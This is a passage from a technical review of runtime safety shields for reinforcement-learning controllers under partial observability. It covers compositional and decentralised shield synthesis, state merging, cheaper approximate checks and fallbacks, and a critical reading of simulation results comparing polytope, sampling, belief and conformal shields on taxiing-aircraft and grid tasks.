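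The combined region can be smaller than the one for the undivided model. In one of their examples, a cell lies just inside the second room. Moving east or south from it might hit an obstacle, so the only safe move is west, back into the first room. From there the robot can try again, and an occasional two-cell move will carry it past the cell to a safe one. It succeeds eventually with probability 1, so the cell is winning in the undivided model. The factored algorithm leaves the cell out because the cell is winning only if its neighbours in the first room are, and they are winning only if the cell is, so neither room's result can be established before the other's.

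On the largest model, a rock-collecting task with 1.2 million states, the centralised computation timed out after an hour, but the factored one finished. Over 10 runs, the planner entered unsafe states an average of 1.9 times per run without a shield and never with the factored shield. When the shield checked actions in the simulated futures as well as the next action, planning time rose from 0.87 to 1.40 seconds per step and the average return fell from 1,008 to 540. When it checked only the next action, the return fell to −119, because the planner still evaluated each action using futures that included unsafe moves.

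Sheng and colleagues warn that their planner approximates the belief with a sample of states, which may leave out an unsafe one. The shield would then look up a support that is too small and could allow a dangerous action. Keeping a separate record of the exact support would fix this. It requires only the set update given earlier, although the support could itself be large for a model with a million states.

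### When sub-shields combine safely

A support can include states in more than one room. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) handles this by giving each sub-shield the part of the support in its own region. The combined shield allows an action only if every sub-shield allows it.

Their proof for the "avoid" part requires that:

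- every state of the full model belongs to at least one sub-model;
- every possible starting state also counts as a starting state in the sub-models that contain it;
- each sub-model includes all states that one action can reach from it, and treats any unsafe state among them as unsafe;
- the sub-models' supports together equal the support of the full model.

Under these conditions, no sequence of allowed actions leads to an unsafe state. If an action could lead to an unsafe state from some state in the current support, at least one sub-model contains both states, so that sub-model's sub-shield blocks the action.

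The conditions do not ensure that the combined shield allows an action. Suppose the support contains one state in the left room, where only a left turn is safe, and one in the right room, where only a right turn is safe. Each sub-shield allows only the turn that is safe in its own room, so the combined shield allows no action. A shield for the full model would have removed this support from its winning region and blocked the earlier move that led to it. Under the combined shield, the machine can reach this support, so it still needs a safe fallback.

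Entering a neighbouring region can cause a similar problem, because the first sub-model stops at the border. The entry state must also be winning in the new region. Sheng and colleagues ensure this by working backwards from the goal. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu add the entry states to the next sub-model's starting states, so the solver looks for a policy that works from them.

The experiments split two of the domains into quadrants. The other two domains, in which an agent evades or intercepts another robot, used 16 sub-models, one for each combination of quadrants that the agent and the robot could be in. Each computation had a time limit of 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

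| Model | Full model: states | Full model: time | Sub-model: states | Sub-models: total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacles, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacles, 20 × 20 | 401 | Timed out | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Fuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Fuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | Timed out | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evading, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
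| Evading, 10 × 10 | 16,391 | Timed out | 7,121 | 1,609 s |
| Intercepting, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercepting, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Timed out | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu say this increases the size of model that shields can handle by two orders of magnitude. The state counts in the table show a smaller gain. Within each domain, the largest model solved in parts is between 1.6 and 5 times the size of the largest one solved whole. They also solved a 16 × 16 evading model in parts, but its full size is unknown because building the whole model timed out. The gain in speed is clearer, since solving in parts was roughly 4 to 7 times faster on the larger models that both methods finished.

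They chose the splits by hand. To automate this, they suggest looking for groups of states with few transitions between them, since such groups would depend less on one another.

Neither of these decomposition methods covers intervals of error rates, but the idea of combining sub-shields partly applies to them. An action's score is the average of its scores within each region, weighted by the probability of being in that region. If every regional score is at least β, the overall score is too, but the overall score can also reach β when a regional score doesn't. For example, with a 99% chance of being in a region where the score is 0.95 and a 1% chance of being in one where it is 0.5, the overall score is 0.9455. The action passes at β = 0.9, but the second region's sub-shield would block it.

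Updating the regional beliefs would be harder, because when the machine may have crossed from one region to another, the new belief in the second region depends on how likely the machine was to be in the first. The sub-models would have to exchange bounds on these probabilities at every step.

### Local shields for several agents

Designers may also want to split the shield when there are several agents that can't communicate. In Yang and Yoshida (2026), *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, a designer specifies which joint states are safe to enter next. Software compiles this specification into a central shield, then derives a local shield for each agent that uses only that agent's observations. Each local shield gives its agent a set of allowed actions, chosen so that every combination of the agents' allowed actions is safe.

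On a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, two agents moving at random collided in 73% of runs. With local shields, they never collided. But when three agents could see only one cell away, the less restrictive shield ran out of safe actions in 41% of runs. This fell to 2% when they could see two cells away.

The method does not make large models easier to shield. The central shield already tracks sets of joint states, and each local shield tracks sets of the central shield's states, so the number of possibilities can grow even faster than the number of supports. The experiments used grids of at most 5 × 5 cells.

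### Merging states

A system with continuous motion has infinitely many states, so a designer must merge them before any of these shields can run. With the three ranges per variable that Scarbro and Mangal use for the cart and pole, each range of pole angles covers about 10 degrees. Finer ranges would describe the motion better, but with four variables, the number of states grows with the fourth power of the number of ranges:

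| Ranges per variable | States, including failure | Linear programs per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 68 |
| 3 | 82 | 328 |
| 4 | 257 | 1,028 |
| 5 | 626 | 2,504 |
| 10 | 10,001 | 40,004 |

With two ranges per variable, the model would be about the size of the taxiing model, for which the polytope shield is practical, but the guarantee would apply to a very crude description of the cart.

A designer can account for some of this error by lowering γ, the probability that an allowed action keeps the system in the safe set. If the finite model overstates this probability by up to 0.05 and β = 0.95, the safety bound for a 15-step run falls from 0.46 to 0.21.

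The belief update also depends on the transition probabilities, so lowering γ does not correct it. The middle range of pole angles runs from about −5 to 5 degrees. A pole that has just entered it from the left is probably near −5 degrees and unlikely to leave on the right at the next step. A pole that has been drifting right for several steps may be close to 5 degrees and about to leave. The finite model has a single probability for leaving on the right, which can't be correct in both cases. The true belief may therefore lie outside the polytope.

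To keep the shield sound, the designer would also need intervals for the transition probabilities. The backward test can handle these intervals, provided they hold whatever happened before. The polytope's linear programs would need a variable for the probability that flows between each pair of connected states. With 82 states, that could mean up to 6,724 extra variables per program, which would offset some of the time saved by merging.

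### Why merged states have wider error rates

Merging also makes perception less certain. In the taxiing data, the 95% interval for the rate of "centre" is about 33% to 43% at the far left and 61% to 64% at the left. If a designer merges these two positions, the rate for the merged state depends on how often the aircraft is in each, so it could be anything from about 33% to 64%.

Pooling the test images would give a much narrower interval, but it would be misleading because it would describe the mix of positions in the test set, and a different controller might spend far more time at the far left. Scarbro and Mangal estimate separate rates for each state partly to avoid this problem, since those rates do not depend on how often the controller visits the state. Merging states with different rates loses this advantage.

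The effect on the shield depends on which states the designer merges, because the table for a merged state can allow an action only if it is safe in every state that went into it. In the earlier example, a left turn was safe at the left and centre but not at the far left, so merging the far left with either of the others would rule out a left turn in the merged state.

| Model | Lowest score for a left turn |
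|---|---|
| Three separate positions | 0.87 |
| Left and centre merged | 0.85 |
| Far left and left merged | 0.56 |

Merging left and centre does little harm because the turn is safe in both. The wider interval for their combined rate lowers the score by only 0.02. Merging far left and left is much worse, mainly because the shield must then treat the left position as unsafe for the turn. The wider interval adds to the loss because the belief in centre can now range from 0.56 to 0.73 instead of 0.59 to 0.64.

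Merging two states that allow the same actions and have nearly the same error rates can narrow the intervals, because the merged state has more test images and the union bound covers fewer rates. A designer could therefore start with a fine grid and merge only neighbouring states that meet both conditions and behave alike under every action.

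## Running the expensive check only when it matters

Many of a shield's decisions are easy. If an aircraft is almost certainly at the centre of the taxiway, a rough calculation can show that it is safe to turn left. If it is probably at the far left, one plausible belief is enough to rule out the turn. A designer can reserve the full computation for close cases, but this reduces the work only slightly if the shield still has to update its envelope at every step.

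### Settling easy cases from both sides

The exact rule compares β with an action's lowest score over all reachable beliefs. Two cheaper numbers can often settle the comparison:

- The action's score at any one reachable belief is an upper limit on its lowest score. If this number is below β, the exact rule blocks the action.
- A quick but sound calculation can give a lower limit. If this number is at least β, the shield can admit the action.

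The shield needs the full computation only if β lies between them.

The upper limit can take almost no computation. The error rates estimated from the test images lie inside their confidence intervals, so the belief that the single-belief shield tracks is always reachable. Whenever that shield blocks an action, the exact rule would block it too. A list of sampled beliefs gives a lower and more useful limit, but Scarbro and Mangal measured 21.2 milliseconds per call for their sampling shield in the taxiing model, about a quarter of the polytope shield's 83.1 milliseconds. The samples must come from real updates that start at the initial belief, because a point picked from inside the envelope may be unreachable, and a low score there doesn't show that the exact rule would block the action.

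For the lower limit, let m be the lowest possible probability, just before the latest reading, that the aircraft is in a state that allows the action. Let w₁ be the lowest rate of the reading in any of those states, and w₂ its highest rate in any state that forbids the action. The score after the reading is then at least

m·w₁ / (m·w₁ + (1 − m)·w₂).

This is sound because it gives every allowed state the worst rate found among them. It is often too pessimistic for the same reason.

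In the taxiing example, the aircraft was at the far left with probability 0.2, at the left with 0.3 and at the centre with 0.5 before the network output "centre". A left turn is forbidden only at the far left, so m is 0.8. The lowest rate in the other two positions is 0.61, and the highest rate at the far left is 0.43. The formula gives 0.488/0.574, or about 0.85. The single belief scores 0.89. The decision then depends on the threshold:

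| β | Lower limit, 0.85 | Single belief, 0.89 | Decision on the left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Above β | Above β | Admit without further work |
| 0.90 | Below β | Below β | Block without further work |
| 0.86 | Below β | Above β | Solve the linear program, which gives 0.87, and admit |
| 0.88 | Below β | Above β | Solve the linear program, which gives 0.87, and block |

A shield can avoid some close cases because a machine needs only one admissible action at a time. Going straight is safe in all three positions, so the aircraft could do that instead of waiting for a decision on the left turn. This keeps the guarantee, but the aircraft takes the controller's preferred action less often.

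The two limits also help when error rates stay fixed for a whole run, which makes the exact test hard. The backward test is still sound in that case, so it can give the lower limit, and a sample of fixed tables can give the upper one. In the earlier example of the robot with the "on" and "off" sensor, the backward test gave 0.69 and the exact lowest score was 0.82. At β = 0.65, the shield could admit the action without running the exact test.

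### The cost of skipped updates

In the taxiing model, updating the envelope requires 64 linear programs, while testing all three actions requires 3. If the shield skips only the tests, it saves at most 3 of the 67 programs.

Skipping the update as well saves much more computation, but usually only until a decision is close. Suppose the quickly computed limits settle nine decisions in a row and the tenth is close. Each envelope depends on the previous one, so the shield must now process all ten actions and readings in order before it can decide. At 83.1 milliseconds each, this takes about 0.83 seconds, and the delay comes at the decision where the shield is most needed. The shield avoids this work entirely only if no later decision in the run is close. A shield with spare time between decisions could use it to process the backlog, which would shorten the delay without reducing the total work.

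Another option is to update coordinate bounds at every step by sorting, which takes little compute, and to start the more precise calculation from those bounds when a case is close. Any looseness in the bounds then carries over into the result.

The backward test goes through the stored history from scratch each time, so if the shield skips it for nine steps, the tenth test takes no more computation than it otherwise would. The unrolling method of Junges and colleagues has the same advantage. With 16 states, though, the backward test takes so little computation that a filter in front of it would save little. The two-sided test is more useful when a shield has to solve linear programs, for example because error rates are linked across states.

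### Switching the shield off where the controller is safe

If a designer already knows that a controller behaves safely in some situations, the shield doesn't have to run in them. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, find these situations before deployment. They work with controllers that are neural networks and proceed in five steps:

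1. An algorithm called ε-ProVe divides the network's possible inputs into regions and tests random inputs from each. It keeps splitting regions until it finds no unsafe decisions in the sample or gives up and labels the region unsafe.
2. Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks, checks every region that passed. If it finds an unsafe input that the sampling missed, the region becomes unsafe.
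3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones. In one task there were about 60,000 of them, and searching such a long list at every step would be slow.
4. An optional step rewrites the regions as a compact logical formula.
5. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input falls in an unsafe region.

The merged regions can include some safe inputs. This makes the shield run more often than necessary but doesn't affect safety.

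Corsi and colleagues' five best controllers for Particle World, a simple navigation task, had no collisions in 100 random trials, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. A conventional shield prevented the collisions but multiplied each run's computing time by 31 to 40, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. The table shows the savings for five controllers in Particle World and five in Mapless Navigation, in which a robot crosses an unknown area using only its local sensors.

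| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on which the selective shield ran | 28.6–44.5% | 1.3–61.7% |
| Computing time, shield always on | 31.1–40.0× | 4.4–4.8× |
| Computing time, selective shield | 13.1–21.5× | 1.5–3.6× |
| Time saved | 40.7–64.8% | 20.5–71.1% |

Running the shield less often doesn't remove all the overhead. One Mapless Navigation controller needed it on only 1.3% of steps, but its runs still took 1.6 times as long as without a shield. Most of the remaining overhead is probably time spent checking which region the input is in.

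The preparation is slow but happens only once per controller. In Particle World, the formal proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours on a cluster with 160 processors, while the sampling took 4 to 8 minutes. Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs for Mapless Navigation, so the regions there are only probably safe. The regions are specific to one network, so a designer who retrains the controller would have to repeat the work.

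The method assumes the controller's input fully describes the situation. With a hidden state, the same input can be safe or unsafe depending on the belief. Scarbro and Mangal's controllers take the last ten pairs of observations and actions as input. The taxiing model has 16 observations and 3 actions, which gives 48 possible pairs and about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible inputs. Two runs can also share their last ten pairs but lead to different beliefs because of what happened earlier. The verifier would therefore have to prove that the network's choice scores at least β for every combination of input and belief that can occur together.

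Even with such a proof, the shield would have to check whether the current belief was in a safe region. If it used the polytope for this check, it would still need the 64 programs per update and would save only the tests of individual actions. The method would save more time if the shield compared quickly computed bounds on the belief with the safe regions at every step. It would then need the full computation only if the bounds extended outside those regions.

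### Looking only a few steps ahead

A shield can also save computation by analysing only the situations that the machine could soon reach. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) describes a service robot in a factory whose corridors are too narrow for it to pass other robots. The robot chooses a direction only at crossings, so the shield can use the time spent in each corridor to prepare for the next choice. The shield builds a small model of the positions that the robots could reach by the next crossing and during a fixed number of steps afterwards. For each corridor the robot could take next, it computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within those steps.

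The extended version, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), tests this on a two-player game of Snake. The researchers timed 200 computations for each setting:

| Steps analysed after the next choice | Computing time |
|---|---|
| Up to 17 | Under 1 second in every case |
| 20 | Under 1 second on average, about 3 seconds at worst |
| Close to 30 | More than 10 seconds on average, minutes at worst |

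The computation time grows exponentially with the horizon but hardly changes with the length of the snakes, even though longer snakes make the full model exponentially larger. For comparison, Könighofer and colleagues cite a shield for a similar setting that analysed every state in advance with a horizon of 10 steps and took about 6 hours to compute.

A short horizon can miss a danger that is already unavoidable. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of a robot that looks two steps ahead. It avoids a nearby vat of acid but steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another. The paper addresses this by learning to estimate the risk beyond the horizon, which allows a longer view without longer simulations. But the estimate can be too low, so it doesn't give the same guarantee as an exact calculation.

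Könighofer and colleagues keep the machine from getting stuck by comparing each option with the safest one available. If an option has risk r and the safest has risk r*, the shield allows the option when δr ≤ r*, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5 and risks of 2%, 3% and 10%, it allows the first two options. With risks of 60% and 90%, it allows both. The rule always allows at least one option, but it sets no fixed limit on risk. They also describe a version with a fixed limit, which uses the safest option if none meets the limit.

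They leave unreliable sensors to future work. If the state were hidden, the shield would have to look ahead from every position the machine might be in. If the sensor readings ruled out few positions, this look-ahead could cover most of the model.

Working during an action is easier to apply to belief updates. Once the controller has chosen an action, a polytope shield can start preparing an envelope for each reading that might follow. The taxiing model has 16 possible readings, so this would take about 1.3 seconds on one processor core, or about 0.08 seconds on 16 cores with no overhead. The 50-state obstacle grid has three possible readings, so it needs only three updates. Most of the prepared envelopes are never used, which increases the total work, but the right one can be ready as soon as the reading arrives.

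### A slow check with a fast fallback

Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on how long their shield takes, so they recommend it only where the machine has an alternative such as waiting. Scarbro and Mangal similarly think the polytope shield suits small models or infrequent checks. If the check is late, the machine uses a fallback action until the result arrives.

A late result may also be out of date. Suppose a robot's belief puts 0.90 on cells 1 and 2, 0.08 on cell 3 and 0.02 on cell 4, which is right before a drop. A forward move scores 0.98, so it passes at β = 0.95. If the robot moves forward one cell during the calculation, it now has a 0.08 probability of being in cell 4 and a 0.02 probability of having already fallen. Another forward move would score only 0.90. A slow shield must therefore calculate the score for the time when the action will begin, accounting for whatever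 the machine does in the meantime.

Waiting is a good fallback for a robot in an empty corridor, but not for a cart that balances a pole, because the pole falls if the cart does nothing. An aircraft in flight can't stop at all. Such machines need a fallback that actively keeps them safe, and confirmation that it will work before they depend on it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) requires the designer to supply a simple backup controller and a set of safe states that the machine never leaves under that controller, as long as disturbances stay within known limits. Before the learned controller acts, the shield checks that the backup could then return the machine to this set within N steps without passing through an unsafe state. If the check fails, the backup takes over immediately. The previous check has already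 shown that the backup can recover from the current state.

This order also suits a slow shield, because if the next check isn't finished in time, the machine can follow the recovery route that the last completed check confirmed. Each check allows a small probability of error, and these probabilities add up over the run. To keep the total below 1% over 1,000 steps, each check can allow an error probability of at most 0.001%.

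Goodall assumes that each sensor gives the true value plus random noise of a known size. TaxiNet's errors are much harder to handle, since it often mistakes the far left for the centre. A fallback for the taxiing aircraft would have to work from every position that is still reasonably likely. No steering action works if the aircraft could be either at the far left pointing left or at the far right pointing right. Braking might work, but Scarbro and Mangal's model doesn't include it. A designer would have to add it and show that stopping on the taxiway is safe, which depends on other traffic.

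Stopping also makes new readings less informative. The belief update treats each reading as fresh evidence, but a stationary camera takes nearly the same picture every time. If the network mistakes the far left for the centre once, it will probably repeat the mistake for as long as the aircraft stands still. The chance of a repeated error could then be far above 43%, the top of its interval, and the shield's guarantee would no longer hold. After several identical readings, the shield might allow a left turn that takes the aircraft off the taxiway. To prevent this, a designer could have the shield count repeated readings from a stationary aircraft only once.

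## What the cheaper shields cost in safety

If the polytope shield is too slow for a machine, the designer has to use a faster shield. To measure how this affects safety, Scarbro and Mangal simulated five shields on the same four tasks and counted how often the machine failed, got stuck or survived. The polytope shield could run on only two of the tasks. It clearly reduced failures on one and probably did on the other, but it also stopped many runs that would have ended safely under a simpler shield.

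### The tasks and the runs

| Task | States | Steps per run | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | 16 | 20 | 16, which often confuse nearby positions |
| Grid with obstacles | 50 | 25 | Only 3, each of which fits many positions |
| Cart and pole | 82 | 15 | 82, which nearly identify the state |
| Grid with limited fuel | 344 | 30 | Nothing direct about fuel or imminent collisions |

The two grids are adapted from earlier work on support shields. In the original obstacle task described by Carr and colleagues, a robot crosses a maze with traps. Its exact starting position and the distance it travels with each move are uncertain, and it senses only whether it is on a trap or at the exit. In the original fuel task, a rover crosses a grid from corner to corner around a diagonal obstacle. It can recharge at stations, and its position and battery sensors are noisy.

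The sensor noise in both grids is synthetic, while the taxiing error rates come from TaxiNet's pooled results on bright and dark images from Boeing. According to *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, pooling is equivalent to choosing the lighting at random at every step. A real aircraft would usually taxi in the same light throughout, so its errors would come in longer streaks.

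Each task has one controller, a deep Q-network (DQN), which is a neural network that learns by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually bring. Scarbro and Mangal trained it for 500 runs without a shield. The reward was 0.1 for every step survived, 10 for reaching the end of the run, and -10 for a failure. There was no reward for progress towards a goal, so a "safe" run means only that the machine survived.

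In the tests, the controller proposes an action at each step. If the shield blocks it, the simulation picks one of the admitted actions at random. If no action is admitted, the run counts as stuck. How bad this is depends on the machine. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a system that can abort or hand over to a person could treat getting stuck as an early warning.

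Scarbro and Mangal tried nine safety thresholds between 0.5 and 0.95, with 200 runs for each condition. Under "uniform" perception, the simulation draws the true error rates at random from their intervals. Under "adversarial" perception, it uses one fixed table of rates, chosen by a search algorithm to make runs fail or get stuck.

The adversarial table is probably far from the worst possible. For the taxiing task, the search covered 100 tables and evaluated each on only five runs. It also optimised the table against the polytope shield where that shield could run, then reused the table for the other shields. On the obstacle grid, the single-belief shield failed less often under adversarial perception (12%) than under uniform perception (16%).

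### Settings with the fewest failures

The first comparison uses the threshold at which each shield had its lowest failure rate. The observation shield in the table forms its belief from the latest reading alone. These are the results under uniform perception, with 95% confidence intervals for the failure rates:

| Task | Shield | β | Fail | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Polytope | 0.90 | 25.5% (20–32) | 21.5% | 53% |
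| Taxiing | Sampling | 0.95 | 26.5% (21–33) | 26.5% | 47% |
| Taxiing | Single-belief | 0.95 | 35.5% (29–43) | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing | Observation | 0.95 | 8.5% (5–13) | 91.5% | 0% |
| Taxiing | Support | – | 9% (5–14) | 91% | 0% |
| Obstacles | Polytope | 0.95 | 5.5% (3–10) | 80.5% | 14% |
| Obstacles | Sampling | 0.95 | 8.5% (5–13) | 86% | 5.5% |
| Obstacles | Single-belief | 0.95 | 16% (11–22) | 52.5% | 31.5% |
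| Obstacles | Observation | 0.95 | 1% (0–4) | 99% | 0% |
| Obstacles | Support | – | 1% (0–4) | 99% | 0% |

The observation and support shields had low failure rates only because they stopped almost every run. Every run they didn't stop ended in failure.

The polytope shield's advantage is clearest on the obstacle grid, where its failure rate is 10.5 percentage points lower than the single-belief shield's at the same threshold (±6 points at 95% confidence). But its share of safe runs is also lower, at 14% compared with 31.5%, so it loses about 17 safe runs for every 10 failures it prevents. Under adversarial perception, the failure rates were 7.5% with the polytope shield and 12% with the single-belief shield, a difference that could be due to chance.

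The evidence from the taxiing task is weaker. The table shows a difference of 10 points, give or take 9, but it compares different thresholds, each chosen as the best of nine. The results at matching thresholds are less consistent:

| β | Failures, polytope shield | Failures, single-belief shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 25.5% | 36% |
| 0.95 | 34% | 35.5% |

Raising the threshold makes the polytope shield stricter, so the rise in its failure rate from 25.5% to 34% is probably mostly chance. The lowest of nine noisy results also tends to look better than a repeat of the experiment would. Combining the results for both thresholds gives a difference of about 6 points, give or take 6.5. Under adversarial perception, the difference at β = 0.95 was larger, with failure rates of 27% and 37.5%.

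Two other sets of taxiing results suggest a smaller benefit from the polytope shield. In the first version of the paper, which drew the random error rates differently, 40% of runs failed with the polytope shield and 44% with the single-belief shield. A later experiment varied the confidence level used to build the intervals. At β = 0.9 under adversarial perception, the polytope shield's lowest failure rate was 27%, with 53.5% of runs safe, and the single-belief shield's lowest was 29.5%, with 70% safe.

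The tests can't show whether the polytope shield fails less often than the sampling shield. If their true failure rates on the obstacle grid are 5.5% and 8.5%, an experiment would need about 1,100 runs per shield to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An experiment would need about 30,000 runs per shield to have the same chance of detecting the one-point difference in the taxiing task. The sampling shield may therefore provide most of the safety benefit on the obstacle grid in about a tenth of the computing time, but it offers no guarantee.

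### Settings with the most safe runs

The ranking changes if the designer chooses each threshold to maximise safe runs instead. Under uniform perception, the results are:

| Task | Shield | β | Fail | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Single-belief | 0.90 | 36% | 1% | 63% |
| Taxiing | Sampling | 0.65 | 39% | 1% | 60% |
| Taxiing | Polytope | 0.90 | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Taxiing | Observation | 0.85 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
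| Obstacles | Single-belief | 0.90 | 30% | 28% | 42% |
| Obstacles | Sampling | 0.85 | 21.5% | 46% | 32.5% |
| Obstacles | Polytope | 0.80 | 20.5% | 48.5% | 31% |
| Obstacles | Observation | 0.90 | 12.5% | 78% | 9.5% |

The single-belief shield now comes first on both tasks, as it does under adversarial perception. It leads the polytope shield by about 10 points on each task, barely enough to rule out chance. The differences between the sampling and polytope shields are too small to rule out chance.

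The single-belief shield's taxiing results also show how much the selection rule matters. The lowest-failure rule picks β = 0.95 over 0.90, even though the higher value prevented only one failure in 200 runs and caused 29 more runs to get stuck.

Which shield is best depends on how much worse a failure is than a stuck run. Suppose a safe run has a penalty of 0, a stuck run 1 and a failure r. For the taxiing task at β = 0.90, the average penalty per 100 runs is 36r + 1 with the single-belief shield and 25.5r + 21.5 with the polytope shield, so the polytope shield is better if r is above about 2. But if r is above about 3.1, leaving the aircraft parked is better than using the polytope shield, because its penalty is only 100.

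So the polytope shield is the best choice only in a narrow range. The published settings for the obstacle grid give a similar range, about 2.7 to 3.5. An aircraft that leaves the taxiway probably does far more than three times as much harm as one that stops and waits for help. With these failure rates, the designer would do better to improve the camera, the network or the controller before using any shield.

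### The guarantee and the observed failures

A sound shield can still allow many failures. For a 20-step taxiing run at β = 0.95, the formal bound on the probability of staying safe is only 0.358. In the simulation under uniform perception, the aircraft avoided failure in 66% of runs at that threshold. The other results for the polytope shield were also well above the bound:

| Task | Perception | β | Guaranteed | Runs without a failure |
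|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Uniform | 0.90 | 12.2% | 74.5% |
| Taxiing | Uniform | 0.95 | 35.8% | 66.0% |
| Taxiing | Adversarial | 0.95 | 35.8% | 73.0% |
| Obstacles | Uniform | 0.95 | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Obstacles | Adversarial | 0.95 | 27.7% | 92.5% |

The bound does not predict the failure rate well. The two tasks have similar bounds at β = 0.95, but the taxiing task had about six times as many failures under uniform perception. Scarbro and Mangal think the taxiing failures mainly reflect how little the camera shows, since a shield can't recover information the camera doesn't capture.

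The last column also includes stuck runs. Only 14% of the obstacle runs reached the end safely, less than the guaranteed 27.7%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem doesn't cover stuck runs.

### Conformal prediction

Scarbro and colleagues built a different shield for the taxiing aircraft using conformal prediction. This method replaces the network's single estimate with a set of possible states. A separate collection of labelled images determines how large the sets must be to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

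This takes little computation and requires no model of the camera's error rates. But the 95% is an average over the states in the labelled images, and it holds only if the images seen during operation come from the same distribution. A controller can break this assumption by steering the aircraft into positions that are rare in the labelled images. The shield also doesn't use earlier readings to rule out states. Even if the 95% held at every step and the errors were independent, every set would contain the true state in only 36% of 20-step runs.

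Scarbro and Mangal compared this shield with their own on the taxiing task. They kept the aircraft's motion and the controller but used the simulated perception data from the conformal study, so these results aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Under uniform perception, they were:

| Shield | Setting | Fail | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, fewest failures | 99.5% confidence | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
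| Conformal, most safe runs | 95% confidence | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Polytope, best on both measures | β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |
| Sampling, fewest failures | β = 0.80 | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| Sampling, most safe runs | β = 0.70 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| Single-belief, best on both measures | β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |

At 99.5% confidence, the conformal shield stopped 171 of the 200 runs, and 25 of the other 29 failed. At 95%, it stopped none, but three quarters failed. The single-belief shield had more safe runs than the conformal shield at either setting, and fewer failures than it had at 95%.

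Scarbro and Mangal write that the conformal shield, at its best setting, had more safe runs than both the polytope and sampling shields. In their results, however, 29% of runs were safe with the sampling shield and 25% with the conformal shield. The conformal shield's lead over the polytope shield is only 3 points and could be chance. The paper reports 200 runs for every entry, but the confidence intervals for the three belief-based shields are as wide as 100 runs would produce.

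### The two larger tasks

The results for the cart and the fuel grid don't include the polytope shield. On the cart, this probably makes little difference. Under uniform perception, one of 200 runs failed with the sampling shield (0.5%), and three of 200 failed with each of the single-belief, observation and support shields (1.5%). No runs got stuck. These are too few failures to rank the shields.

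The shields perform alike because a single reading usually identifies the cart's state well enough to choose between its two actions. An observation shield therefore has almost as much useful information as one that tracks a whole set of beliefs. The controller may also be safe without a shield, but the published results include no unshielded runs to test this.

The fuel grid, whose readings hide the dangers, is much harder. Under uniform perception, none of the available shields combined a very low failure rate with a low stuck rate:

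| Shield | β | Fail | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-belief | 0.90 | 0% | 84% | 16% |
| Single-belief | 0.50 | 0.5% | 37.5% | 62% |
| Sampling | 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling | 0.60 | 0.5% | 81% | 18.5% |
| Observation | 0.90 | 0% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Observation | 0.50 | 3% | 0% | 97% |

The observation shield at β = 0.50 looks best if a 3% failure rate is acceptable, but it has no safety guarantee. Even a sound shield with that threshold would guarantee only about a one-in-a-billion chance of staying safe for 30 steps. The good result may be due more to the controller than to the shield, since a shield with a low threshold and no memory may block few of the controller's actions.

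With no failures in 200 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.8%. A single failure can also change which threshold the lowest-failure rule selects. For the single-belief shield, the rule selected β = 0.90 under uniform perception, with 84% of runs stuck, and β = 0.75 under adversarial perception, with 58.5% stuck.

The polytope shield's benefits have therefore been measured only on models with 16 and 50 states, where its computing time matters least. Running the backward test on the cart and the fuel grid would show how many failures the exact rule prevents there and how many more runs it stops.

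## Training a controller under a weaker shield

Running a shield while a controller is learning prevents some accidents and lets the controller adapt to the actions the shield blocks. But learning takes thousands of steps, so a slow shield makes training slow. One solution is to train with a faster, weaker shield, or with none, and use the stronger shield only in operation.

### How much time a shield adds

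Scarbro and Mangal trained each of their controllers for 500 runs with no shield in the loop. They also measured the average time per call for each shield, which was about 0.64 seconds for the polytope shield on the obstacle grid. If a shield had checked every training step, these times imply the following totals:

| Task | Shield | 500 full runs | A million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Single-belief | 0.1 seconds | 9 seconds |
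| Taxiing | Sampling | 3.5 minutes | 5.9 hours |
| Taxiing | Polytope | 14 minutes | 23 hours |
| Obstacles | Single-belief | 0.4 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Obstacles | Polytope | 2.2 hours | 7.4 days |
| Fuel | Sampling | 1.6 hours | 4.4 days |

The totals for 500 runs are upper limits, because many runs fail and end early when the controller has had little training. But designers often train more than once. Training a separate controller for each of the nine safety thresholds would take up to 20 hours of polytope calls on the obstacle grid.

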